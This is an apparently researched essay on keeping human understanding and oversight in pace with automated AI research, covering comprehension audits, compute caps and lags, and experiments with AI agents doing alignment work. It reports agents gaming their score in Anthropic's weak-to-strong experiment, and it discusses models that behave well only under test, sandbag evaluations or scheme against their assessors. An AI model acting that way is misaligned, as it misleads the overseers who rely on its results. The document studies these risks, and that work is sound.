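A weaker supervisor might also train a stronger model without judging every answer correctly. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, with a small model in the role of the human. The small model labelled training examples, making some mistakes, and a larger model learned from those labels. The researchers hoped that the larger model would pick up what the supervisor meant and not copy its errors. They measured:

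gap recovered = (result − weak supervisor's score) / (strong model's best score − weak supervisor's score)

Suppose the supervisor scores 60 percent and the strong model could score 90 percent if trained on correct labels. If the strong model scores 81 percent when trained on the supervisor's labels, it has recovered 21 of the 30 points, or 70 percent of the gap.

On language tasks, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's level after training on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor. This needed an extra training term that encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own answers when they differed from the labels. Results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to what alignment needs, where the simple method recovered only about 10 percent of the gap. In chess puzzles, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap with the same supervisor.

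Weak-to-strong supervision aims to make a strong model do what its weaker supervisor meant, without helping the supervisor understand the work. Even if it succeeds, the supervisor has to trust that the model followed their intent wherever the work is too difficult to check. *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods like this one in production.

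The methods that would save people the most time seem to leave them with the least understanding. When researchers traced Claude's Russian answers to faulty training data, they had to read transcripts, form a hypothesis and search the data, but afterwards they could explain the fault. A company could run automatic reviewers and weak-to-strong training at almost any speed, because neither requires a person to learn anything first.

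## Making human understanding a condition for going on

A rule could make people learn something first, by forbidding anyone to build on a result until someone responsible for it can explain it.

In 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from China and Western countries, produced a statement in Beijing that comes close to asking for human understanding. It would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". But a manager can approve a change without understanding it, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* argues that such approval is meaningless.

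*Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* (Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how approval could become empty. As people hand over more work, their understanding declines. Below a certain level, the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, they still carry out the steps of oversight but no longer control anything. Lin and colleagues propose regularly checking what people understand without AI help, and taking corrective action when they fall short. Understanding may fade gradually, with no sharp point at which oversight fails, but a rule still needs a pass mark, as a driving test does. According to Bodkin and colleagues, the proposal doesn't specify how an AI company would apply the check or what would have to stop after a failure. Their comprehension audit tries to specify both.

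### How a comprehension audit works

Auditors examine one contribution at a time. A contribution is a piece of research that changes what the company builds or believes, such as a new training recipe, an added dataset, or a finished experiment and the conclusion people drew from it. It may include hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result has to answer for all of it, no matter how much of it AI did.

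The auditors should preferably come from outside the company, and they need a specialist's technical knowledge. They first get much the same introduction as a new researcher, then follow the work as it happens, with access to code, experiments and plans. They look for signs that people have stopped paying attention, such as a run of transcripts in which nobody questions what an agent did.

The auditors choose contributions partly at random and partly where something looks wrong. They read the code, results and decision records before telling the team about the audit, so that the team has too little time to learn what it should already know. At the meeting, which might last up to 90 minutes, the contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display a file, but not to analyse it or produce an answer. They must also say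 if they learned something only after accepting the work, because the audit tests what they understood when they accepted it.

No one person has to know everything, but for each important aspect at least one contributor must be able to answer. The depth required depends on the subject:

| Depth | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves, and why people made each important decision |
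| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | What happens inside the model, and the root causes of its behaviour |

A gap in understanding of a minor area results in a conditional pass, with a deadline for fixing it. A single critical gap means failing. A person who understood the work does not fail for a mistake in scientific judgement. If an expert leaves, the remaining team has perhaps two months to relearn an important system. If it hasn't done so by then, it has to stop adding to that system.

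After a failure, the team stops developing the contribution, and the company can't release anything that depends on it, even for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its permission to release, and the company can be forced to withdraw earlier releases. A team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Failing to hold the meeting also suspends the work.

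The penalties apply to the work, not to researchers' careers. Bodkin and colleagues want companies to keep the results out of performance reviews, partly because researchers who fear losing their jobs have a reason to bluff.

### What nobody has to explain

The "limited" tier exempts contributors from explaining why a model behaves as it does. Bodkin and colleagues include the exemption because nobody in the field can explain this, so requiring it would stop all development. The exemption is sensible, but it means the audit leaves out much of what makes alignment hard. If a model had learned to behave well only when it recognised a test, its developers could still explain the training data, the code and every test score, and they would pass the audit.

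An audit could show that people know how the model behaved in their tests without showing that they can predict what it will do elsewhere. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) makes the general point that how much understanding is enough depends on what it is for. Someone may know a training recipe well enough to fix a bug in it, but not nearly well enough to trust the resulting model with the next round of research.

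The exemption could also grow. The audit requires no better understanding of deep learning than is usual in the industry, so the standard would fall if the whole industry understood its newest systems less well. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, gives a reason to expect this. Engineers could in principle rewrite any neural network as an enormous tree of "if" statements that people could read but not understand. Yampolskiy thinks some algorithms may take more intelligence to understand than any person has.

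Within these limits, an audit could still catch a lot. For example, if a researcher had been required to explain to an auditor how Sol got its score in Epoch AI's experiment, they would have needed to look at the repeated training runs that its write-up left out.

### What the audits would cost

An audit programme works by sampling. If a share *f* of contributions would fail and the auditors pick *n* at random, then:

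chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)^n

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

These numbers are useful for a company where understanding has broken down widely, but much less so for finding a rare, dangerous gap. If one contribution in a hundred would fail, auditors would need to check 230 at random to have a 90 percent chance of finding a failure, so they would have to choose what to audit more by warning signs than at random.

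Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits over three months, in which failures would lead to a review but not a halt. It would take two full-time auditors about 1,000 hours and the company's staff about 150, not counting onboarding and system access. The staff's hours would be a very small share of the working time at a company with thousands of researchers, and most of them would go to 22 meetings of 90 minutes with four people in each.

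The main burden of an audit is the study people have to do to pass it. An audit with real consequences would keep the month of study in every round of research, however fast AI becomes. The estimate of 150 hours doesn't include this study. An audit that takes little work to run could therefore slow research a great deal, which is more or less its purpose.

The auditors would also have trouble keeping pace. At the pilot's rate of two audits a week, a company whose generations lasted two weeks would face four audits per generation. If one contribution in ten would fail an audit, four audits would have only a 34 percent chance of finding a failure before the next system was ready. Auditors can be added, but Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that few organisations have the expertise.

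The pilot might also be hard to interpret. Finding no gaps could mean that the staff understood their work or that the audits were poor at detecting ignorance.

### The same test for mathematicians

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, already makes explanation a condition of acceptance. It changed its rules for 2027 because AI lets people write papers on important problems without understanding them. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes the organisers' worry that this will lead to talks by authors who can't answer basic questions about their own papers.

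Each author may submit at most five papers, under their own name, and the organisers post them publicly. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. Every paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one listed author appears and explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, AI may help with the slides but can't give the talk. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

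A correct proof is no longer enough. Since a program like Lean can confirm that a theorem is true, the committee can put more effort into judging whether anyone understands it.

Submissions to STOC roughly doubled despite the cap. Its public list for 2027 has 1,665 papers, compared with about 800 received in each of the two previous years, though there might have been far more without the cap. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, limited authors to 20 papers and newcomers to one, according to its *Submission policies for ICLR 2027*, but didn't ask them to show that they understood their work. STOC's organisers put ICLR's submissions at 60,000, up from 20,000 a year earlier.

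Checking the videos looks manageable. Watching all 1,665 once would take between about 555 and 830 hours, or 6 to 8 hours for each of the committee's 99 members. But the test is weaker than an audit, because authors had two weeks after the paper deadline to prepare their talks and viewers can't ask follow-up questions. STOC will announce its decisions on February 1, 2027, so it is too early to know how often reviewers can tell from the videos that authors don't understand their papers.

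STOC also has an advantage over an AI company, because every author who wants a place at the conference faces the same rule and nobody gets ahead by skipping it.

### Limits with other triggers

Most proposals for slowing AI down limit how fast capabilities grow, how much computing power goes into research, or which models may do the research. They leave people to make use of the extra time and don't test human understanding.

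GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026), by Alan Chan, Christoph Winter and many others, recommends a speed limit on capabilities growth, safety requirements for continued development, and the option of shutting down high-stakes experiments. Its authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic (Olson, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, 2026). They regard an explosion as far from certain but warn that there may be little time to act once one begins.

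Enforcing a speed limit requires measuring speed, and the existing methods aren't very precise. METR's figures for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the method, so the company could be well under a limit of 1.5 times or far over it. Regulators would have to choose a method in advance, and companies would then have a reason to do badly on its tests.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests limiting what goes into the research instead. The simplest of its four options is a temporary pause. Another would make companies use, for example, at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research whose code and results they publish, leaving 5 percent for everything else. Auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety research, because companies would have little reason to develop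 secret advantages in work they had to publish.

A later version, Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), sets the limit directly, with a 15 percent cap on computing power for capabilities research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent a disaster and would use it to negotiate something more durable.

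Lifland and colleagues' third option is a lag, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This would set a minimum time between generations. With a nine-month lag, a chain of four generations would take at least 27 months, so a takeoff through many generations couldn't happen in weeks. But older models would keep working in the meantime, and the lag wouldn't limit how much they could achieve in one generation.

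elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge caps about as good as lags or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. A cap slows research at once, while a lag has more of its effect later. Either needs someone to check how companies use their chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could otherwise break almost any such rule on computing power that nobody monitors.

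The last option limits the risk itself, as estimated by outside assessors. Lifland and colleagues give the example of less than 1 percent existential risk per month. A company that stayed just under that limit for a year would still run a total risk of about 11 percent. Lifland and colleagues also admit that relying on the assessors' judgement makes the system vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

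In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive also argues that capabilities must grow more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up (Amodei, 2026). Bodkin and colleagues describe the plan as relying on "capability checkpoints", so its trigger is the models' abilities rather than the staff's understanding.

| Rule | What sets it off | What people have to understand | A way around it |
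|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension audit | Staff can't explain their work | The work, but not the model's internals | Rehearsed answers or lenient auditors |
| Speed limit | Scores rise too fast | Nothing | Underperforming on the tests |
| Compute cap | Capabilities research uses too much computing power | Nothing | Calling it something else |
| Lag | A model is too new | Nothing, though people have time to study it | Using the model on unmonitored chips |
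| Capability checkpoint | Models reach a set level | Whatever the checkpoint requires | Underperforming on the tests |
| Risk threshold | Assessors estimate too much risk | Enough for the assessors to judge | Choosing lenient assessors |

A lag and an audit complement each other well. A nine-month lag gives people plenty of time to study a model, but they may use it for something else. An audit gives them a reason to study the model, though it doesn't guarantee that they will have enough time.

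Waiting periods can also reduce the speed advantage of highly capable agents over ordinary ones. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that make discoveries by testing hypotheses. The most capable agents nearly always picked a promising hypothesis, while ordinary ones mostly guessed. With no approvals required, a highly capable agent finished a digital task 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When ten of the steps needed a slow approval, it was only 2.8 times as fast. A capable agent wastes little time on bad ideas, so waiting takes up a larger share of its total time. The agents in this simple model couldn't get around the approvals, but real ones might try to.

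### Rivals who don't comply

Companies or countries that skip the study would pull ahead of those that obey the rule. Bodkin and colleagues answer that governments should eventually make the audits compulsory for all the leading companies. That deals with competition inside one country but not with competition from China.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States could slow down without falling behind China because it has about nine times as much AI computing power, and that this matters more than being a few months ahead in research. Suppose American companies spent only 15 percent of their computing power on capabilities research, while Chinese companies spent 64 percent, the share in an example by Larsen and Dean. The American companies together would still use about twice as much computing power on it as the Chinese companies. Parrack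 considers one possible weakness in the argument, which is that China might pool its chips while American companies keep theirs separate.

This defence works better for a compute cap than for a comprehension rule. Extra chips don't help people read faster, so a company that has to wait for its staff to understand the work would lose much of the benefit of having nine times as many chips. The stricter the comprehension rule, the more it depends on rivals accepting it too.

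A slowdown in one country would slow others somewhat. Lifland and colleagues note that Chinese companies learn from American models' outputs and might steal their algorithms, so weaker American models would leave them less to copy. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

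They disagree mainly about how much time safety requires. If it takes a year or two, a country might be able to follow a domestic rule without losing its lead. If it takes a decade, a rule in one country mostly provides time to reach an international agreement.

### Rehearsed explanations

A team that doesn't understand its work could still learn a convincing account of it. Bodkin and colleagues try to prevent this with short notice, records from the time of the decision, and questions the team can't predict. They had Claude Fable draft two fictional cases. In one, a team answers the questions about overall design well and fails only on a follow-up.

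Cramming would defeat only part of the purpose. Someone who studies hard for two days and can then answer unexpected questions understands the work, but too late to have made an informed decision about it. If audits were frequent, people might find it easier to keep up as they went along. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

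Sincere misunderstanding is harder to detect. Yampolskiy notes that an AI could fit its explanations to a person's abilities and limitations, and could lie convincingly. An engineer might believe a model's false account and defend it well. If the auditors use AI to prepare, they could learn the same false account. They would be more likely to notice the error if they reran a key experiment or used a different company's model.

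Auditors can also have reasons not to be thorough. Internal auditors may face pressure from managers before a release, and external ones may depend on the company for income or access. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises the same problem about the industry as a whole, objecting to letting Amodei set the rules when his company is ahead in the race. Bodkin and colleagues' strongest safeguard is a compulsory external audit by an auditor the company doesn't choose.

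### Thresholds that miss the danger

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven of the researchers worked or had worked at leading AI companies. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. One professor expected people to become the bottleneck, after which "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means".

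Even so, they disagreed about red lines, which are limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if crossed. A forecaster described the main difficulty: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the explosion it is supposed to prevent. A benchmark score is easy to check, but a model could reach it without being dangerous, or become dangerous without reaching it. "Autonomous self-improvement" is closer to the real concern, but nobody knows quite how to measure it. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance, or thought a limit set early would hold back useful work and one set late would be useless.

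Almost all of them favoured transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far companies have automated their research. The researchers had invited 182 people, so the 25 who took part were not a random sample, and the interviews took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured. Reporting is also a less timely remedy than it was in 2025, because more can now change between reports.

A comprehension audit doesn't require anyone to guess which capability will be dangerous. It still shares the forecaster's problem of relying on a proxy for safety, which in this case is understanding. A team could pass by explaining every detail of a system it should never have built, or fail because it couldn't explain a harmless one. The argument for the audit is that people who understand their work are more likely to notice danger in time. That seems reasonable, but they could still make a bad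 decision about what to do next.

### Benefits that arrive later

Slower progress would also delay any good AI could do. Amodei, who wants to slow down, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people would die because of a one-year delay.

How much people lose under a rule depends on what it restricts. In Larsen and Dean's example, moving computing power out of capabilities research raises the share of computing power that serves customers from 19 to 51 percent, so doctors and scientists could make more use of existing models. A failed audit stops only the work that depends on the failed contribution. Both rules still delay better models, and the loss from that delay is worth accepting only if people use the time to reduce the risk.

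### What was in force by December 2026

Bodkin and colleagues found no published scheme that makes a leading AI company's staff prove their understanding before they continue. The closest legal requirement they discuss is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that their overseers can understand what the systems can and can't do, but it is vague about how much understanding is enough. Regulators do test nuclear operators' knowledge, but reactors follow well-understood principles. American bank regulators, who have detailed rules for financial models, left generative AI and AI agents out of their 2026 guidance because the technology was changing too fast.

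Companies have accepted more outside scrutiny. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's, and that it could require narrow redactions to their reports but not veto them. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These evaluators would be well placed to carry out comprehension audits. At least one startup, Recursive, aims instead for self-improvement with automated review, though it acknowledges that safety is an unsolved research problem.

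Support for slowing down had grown quickly. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, set out principles for legislation and voluntary steps by Anthropic. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the principles include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

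These were still mostly proposals. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained in November that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice. Leicht expects governments to try pacing soon anyway, and fears they will choose a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one.

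## Can AI assistants do alignment research?

Slowing AI down makes it safer only if somebody uses the extra time well, and several leading researchers want AI to do much of the alignment research in that time. They would train a system good enough to do the research and trustworthy enough to rely on, then run many copies.

### The plan and its history

Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, proposed a version of this plan in 2022. He thought people might never fully solve the alignment problem on their own, but could instead build a "minimal viable product", an AI aligned just enough to help align its successors.

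Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, gave several reasons why aligning an AI research assistant should be easier than aligning a general-purpose agent. The assistant wouldn't need internet access, a long-term memory or goals of its own, and it could be ignorant of most subjects. It also wouldn't have to compete with commercial products, so it would matter less if safety measures made it slow or expensive. But Leike wanted people to examine its research very closely, because that research would shape the next generation of AI and so give a misaligned system a way to gain power.

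In July 2023, OpenAI turned the idea into a programme called Superalignment, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. According to AXRP's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, the team hoped to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years. It planned to first build a trustworthy AI researcher of about human level, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike continued this work at Anthropic.

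By 2026, the companies were predicting when AI research as a whole would be automated. Lermen cites Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, who expected an AI research intern by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that AI research would run without human involvement by the end of 2028. Leike's group at Anthropic has a more modest aim for alignment. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) want to give agents the well-specified problems so that people have more time for vague and risky ones.

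Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe how the full plan would work over many generations. It starts with an AI that isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Copies of this AI and human researchers work out how to align a slightly more capable successor, then estimate the probability that the successor is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the successor helps align the next system, and people hand over a little more of the research each time.

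Small risks add up over such a chain. If each assessment has a 2 percent chance of clearing a scheming system, the chance of at least one such mistake over ten generations is about 18 percent. After the first mistake, the risk would probably rise, because a scheming system would be helping to assess its own successor.

### Is judging easier than producing?

The plan requires people to recognise good alignment research when an AI produces it. Leike argued that judging work is usually much easier than doing it. Sports fans can see who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build.

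His evidence from research comes from NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet when two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on 77 percent of decisions, and 94 percent of the time on accepting the top-rated papers.

The 77 percent agreement rate is less impressive than it looks. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would still have agreed on about 63 percent of them, because both would have rejected most papers. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, since both could have accepted a persuasive but wrong paper.

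Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, sided with Leike, writing that checking work is much easier than producing it in nearly every area of research and development. He was answering Yudkowsky, who doubted that people could verify an AI's contributions to alignment. Yudkowsky has remained just as critical. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, quoted in Transformer's *Book Review*, says that plans to have AI solve alignment "are not what engineers sound like when they respect the problem".

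The alignment researcher John Wentworth made the objection more precise in the comments on Leike's proposal, *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). If developers select research that looks good to a reviewer, they also select research that fools the reviewer. Wentworth argued that of all possible ten-page documents, few would look like a good alignment proposal, and only a tiny fraction of those would be good, because being right is a further and very demanding condition. In another commenter's made-up example, 2^200 possible proposals look promising and 2^100 of them are correct. A promising proposal picked at random then has a 1 in 2^100 chance of being correct, and looking for even more promising ones wouldn't help.

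Christiano replied that this argument applies just as well to proposals written by people. Wentworth answered that people know how they arrived at their own ideas, so they don't have to judge those ideas by appearance alone. He added that an AI might think so differently from people that it would find it easier to invent a human-sounding line of reasoning than to follow one. Christiano accepted that fooling a judge is easier than doing good work if the judge takes only a quick look. But he thought good work soon becomes easier when informed critics spend a long time looking for flaws.

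Judging proposals may take far less effort than producing them and still be too unreliable, and part of the disagreement comes from treating effort and reliability as one question. Suppose an AI writes 10,000 proposals, of which 100 are good. A reviewer who accepts 90 percent of the good ones and 5 percent of the bad ones ends up with 90 good proposals and 495 bad ones. A stricter reviewer, who accepts only 20 percent of the good ones and 0.1 percent of the bad ones, ends up with 20 good and about 10 bad. Leike argued similarly in the comments that missing a good proposal does little harm, because the AI can write more, but accepting a bad one could be disastrous. He doubted that people could be strict enough without help and hoped that AI reviewers would make up the difference.

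Training the AI on the stricter reviewer's decisions could undo that reviewer's advantage. The AI may learn which mistakes the reviewer overlooks, and a larger share of its bad proposals would then pass.

Leike had a good reply to the most pessimistic view, which is that nobody can recognise a sound alignment proposal. If that were true, human researchers would have the same problem, because whoever found the solution couldn't convince anyone else. But another commenter noted that people's proposals mostly contain honest mistakes, and nobody has optimised them to look safe when they aren't.

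The history of encryption offers some support to both sides. One commenter guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth as much effort as learning what makes such a system secure. People still can't prove that AES is secure. Christiano maintained that recognising a good system is easier than inventing one, even in cryptography. If alignment is similar, people may eventually be able to judge proposals, but only after a lot of research into how proposals fail.

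### What people can check

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, makes the dispute easier to settle by dividing research according to how people evaluate it:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from capabilities | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A score improves | Predicting text more accurately | Reducing how often a model flatters users |
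| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Working out why a training method failed | Testing whether a weak supervisor can bring out a strong model's abilities |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | An overall plan for building more general AI | Arguing that an untested system is safe |

Much alignment research is normal science, and Carlsmith expects people to judge it about as well as they judge physics or biology. It has an advantage over those fields, because researchers can look inside a model and repeat an experiment at computer speed. He is more worried about conceptual research, because philosophers and political thinkers have relied on argument for centuries and still disagree about most of the big questions.

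Carlsmith would therefore automate the experimental work first and use it to find better ways of checking the rest. For example, developers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then have physicists who don't know string theory try to reach those results with the AI's help. If the physicists succeeded, the same way of working might help people judge alignment research that they can't evaluate on their own. Such a test would be harder to run in philosophy, where there are few agreed answers to compare with.

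This order makes sense, but somebody still has to do the conceptual work of deciding what all the experiments imply about the next system. Carlsmith agrees, and is cautiously optimistic that building the first good AI alignment researcher won't require a major conceptual advance of this kind.

### Must the assistant already be aligned?

Carlsmith argues that how much people need to trust an AI doing alignment research depends on how well they can check its work. This is his answer to the objection that the plan is circular because people would need an aligned AI to find out how to align AI. He compares the problem to a detective hearing an alibi. A detailed, consistent story is good evidence from an ordinary suspect, who would struggle to make one up, but poor evidence from a superintelligence.

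If people could check every result thoroughly, even a scheming AI might produce useful research. Carlsmith finds the idea of using such an AI frightening and would do it only briefly, if at all. The AI could look for other ways to do harm, such as manipulating the staff. It could also withhold its best ideas, and checking the work it handed over wouldn't reveal what was missing.

Conceptual research would need an assistant that people had good reason to believe wasn't scheming. It wouldn't have to be perfectly aligned, as long as people could catch its ordinary faults, such as flattery or cheating on tests. In 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that existing models were scheming. He also found it plausible that the first AI able to do expert alignment research wouldn't be scheming, at least if it arrived soon and was trained in much the same way as those models. But if Selsam is right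 that models increasingly behave well because they recognise tests, developers will find it harder to confirm that a model isn't scheming.

Christiano says Yudkowsky expects an AI smart enough to help with alignment to be dangerous already. Christiano himself expects AI to give useful help before it becomes dangerous. He predicted in 2022 that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could also greatly speed up alignment research. METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic had roughly reached that doubling by October 2026. But METR measured only capability, so the part of the prediction about alignment needs separate evidence.

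### Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment

Wen and colleagues published the best-known test in April 2026. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one's imperfect labels. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and the strong one 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. As in OpenAI's 2023 study, the score was the share of the performance gap recovered, with 1 meaning all of it.

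Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents then worked in parallel for five days. They proposed their own ideas, ran experiments, and shared results and code with one another. They reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 is large, but the comparison was uneven. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours between them, and they were tuning old methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge made the final test more like a practice test.

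The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem:

- In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct, so they could ignore the weak supervisor.
- In programming, they ran the code to see whether it worked, which bypassed both models.
- They trained the same method with many random starting points and kept the luckiest result.
- They changed one answer at a time and watched whether the score went up, which revealed the correct label.

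None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. When they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours, which would have made the search impractical.

The methods worked less reliably outside the original task. The researchers applied two of them to mathematics and programming, adjusting only the settings. The best method worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics. They then tried one of the top methods, which had scored 0.78, on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily be chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they used the method badly, because they tried only one simple way of getting the model's preferences.

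People could still understand what the agents had done. For example, one method kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best matched how the strong model already grouped similar texts. Wen and colleagues wouldn't have thought of some of these ideas, but understanding and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. This supports Leike's view for work that has a score. Wen and colleagues expect the ideas to become harder to follow if agents are rewarded only for results, and suggest training the agents to keep their work understandable.

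### Repairing ten alignment failures

A second group at Anthropic gave agents a task closer to everyday alignment work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

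In response to the earlier cheating, Chen and colleagues kept the test questions from the agents and used a hidden benchmark to check whether improvements carried over to new situations. The score was the geometric mean of the results on several benchmarks, so an agent couldn't do well by improving on one and neglecting the others. A geometric mean multiplies the results and takes a root. If a method closed 60 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, it would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 40 percent.

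The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning a method hoping for a lucky score. The reported results include none of these attempts.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours on ideas for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues don't consider the comparison fair, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. More surprisingly, agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction.

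The repairs may have made the models worse at following instructions. The models' instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Some of that could be noise, but noise wouldn't normally lower all ten scores. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly harmed the models' general abilities, but their check could miss a drop of about 11 points.

In the trial most relevant to a takeoff, the agent was slightly weaker than the model it was aligning. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received only part of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. The winning method needed only about 2,400 training examples. But the agent was trying to raise the model's score on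 that same audit, so the result can't show how the model would behave in situations the audit doesn't cover.

Another version of the paper, more carefully titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), notes that nobody tested whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The improvements would have to survive such training in recursive self-improvement.

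These agents also had fewer restrictions than Leike had hoped for in 2022. They searched the web, kept memory files between sessions, and wrote and ran their own training programs. Removing internet access made no detectable difference in the one run where this was tried, so that safeguard at least might not hinder them much.

### Combining the evidence

Even if agents do good work on each problem, people still have to judge what the combined results imply about the next system. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think this step could go badly wrong even if the agents aren't scheming. They are mainly concerned that the same mistake can affect several pieces of evidence.

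Suppose people think a new system is as likely to be scheming as not. AI agents then write ten papers, each reporting a reassuring result that is twice as likely if the system isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. But if all ten depend entirely on the same assumption about how models behave, they provide no more evidence than one paper, and the chance is still 33 percent. A company that treated them as independent would underestimate the chance of scheming by a factor of hundreds, even if each paper was sound when judged individually.

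Human researchers share assumptions too, but probably fewer than copies of one model do. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", a name that the model taking the test might see.

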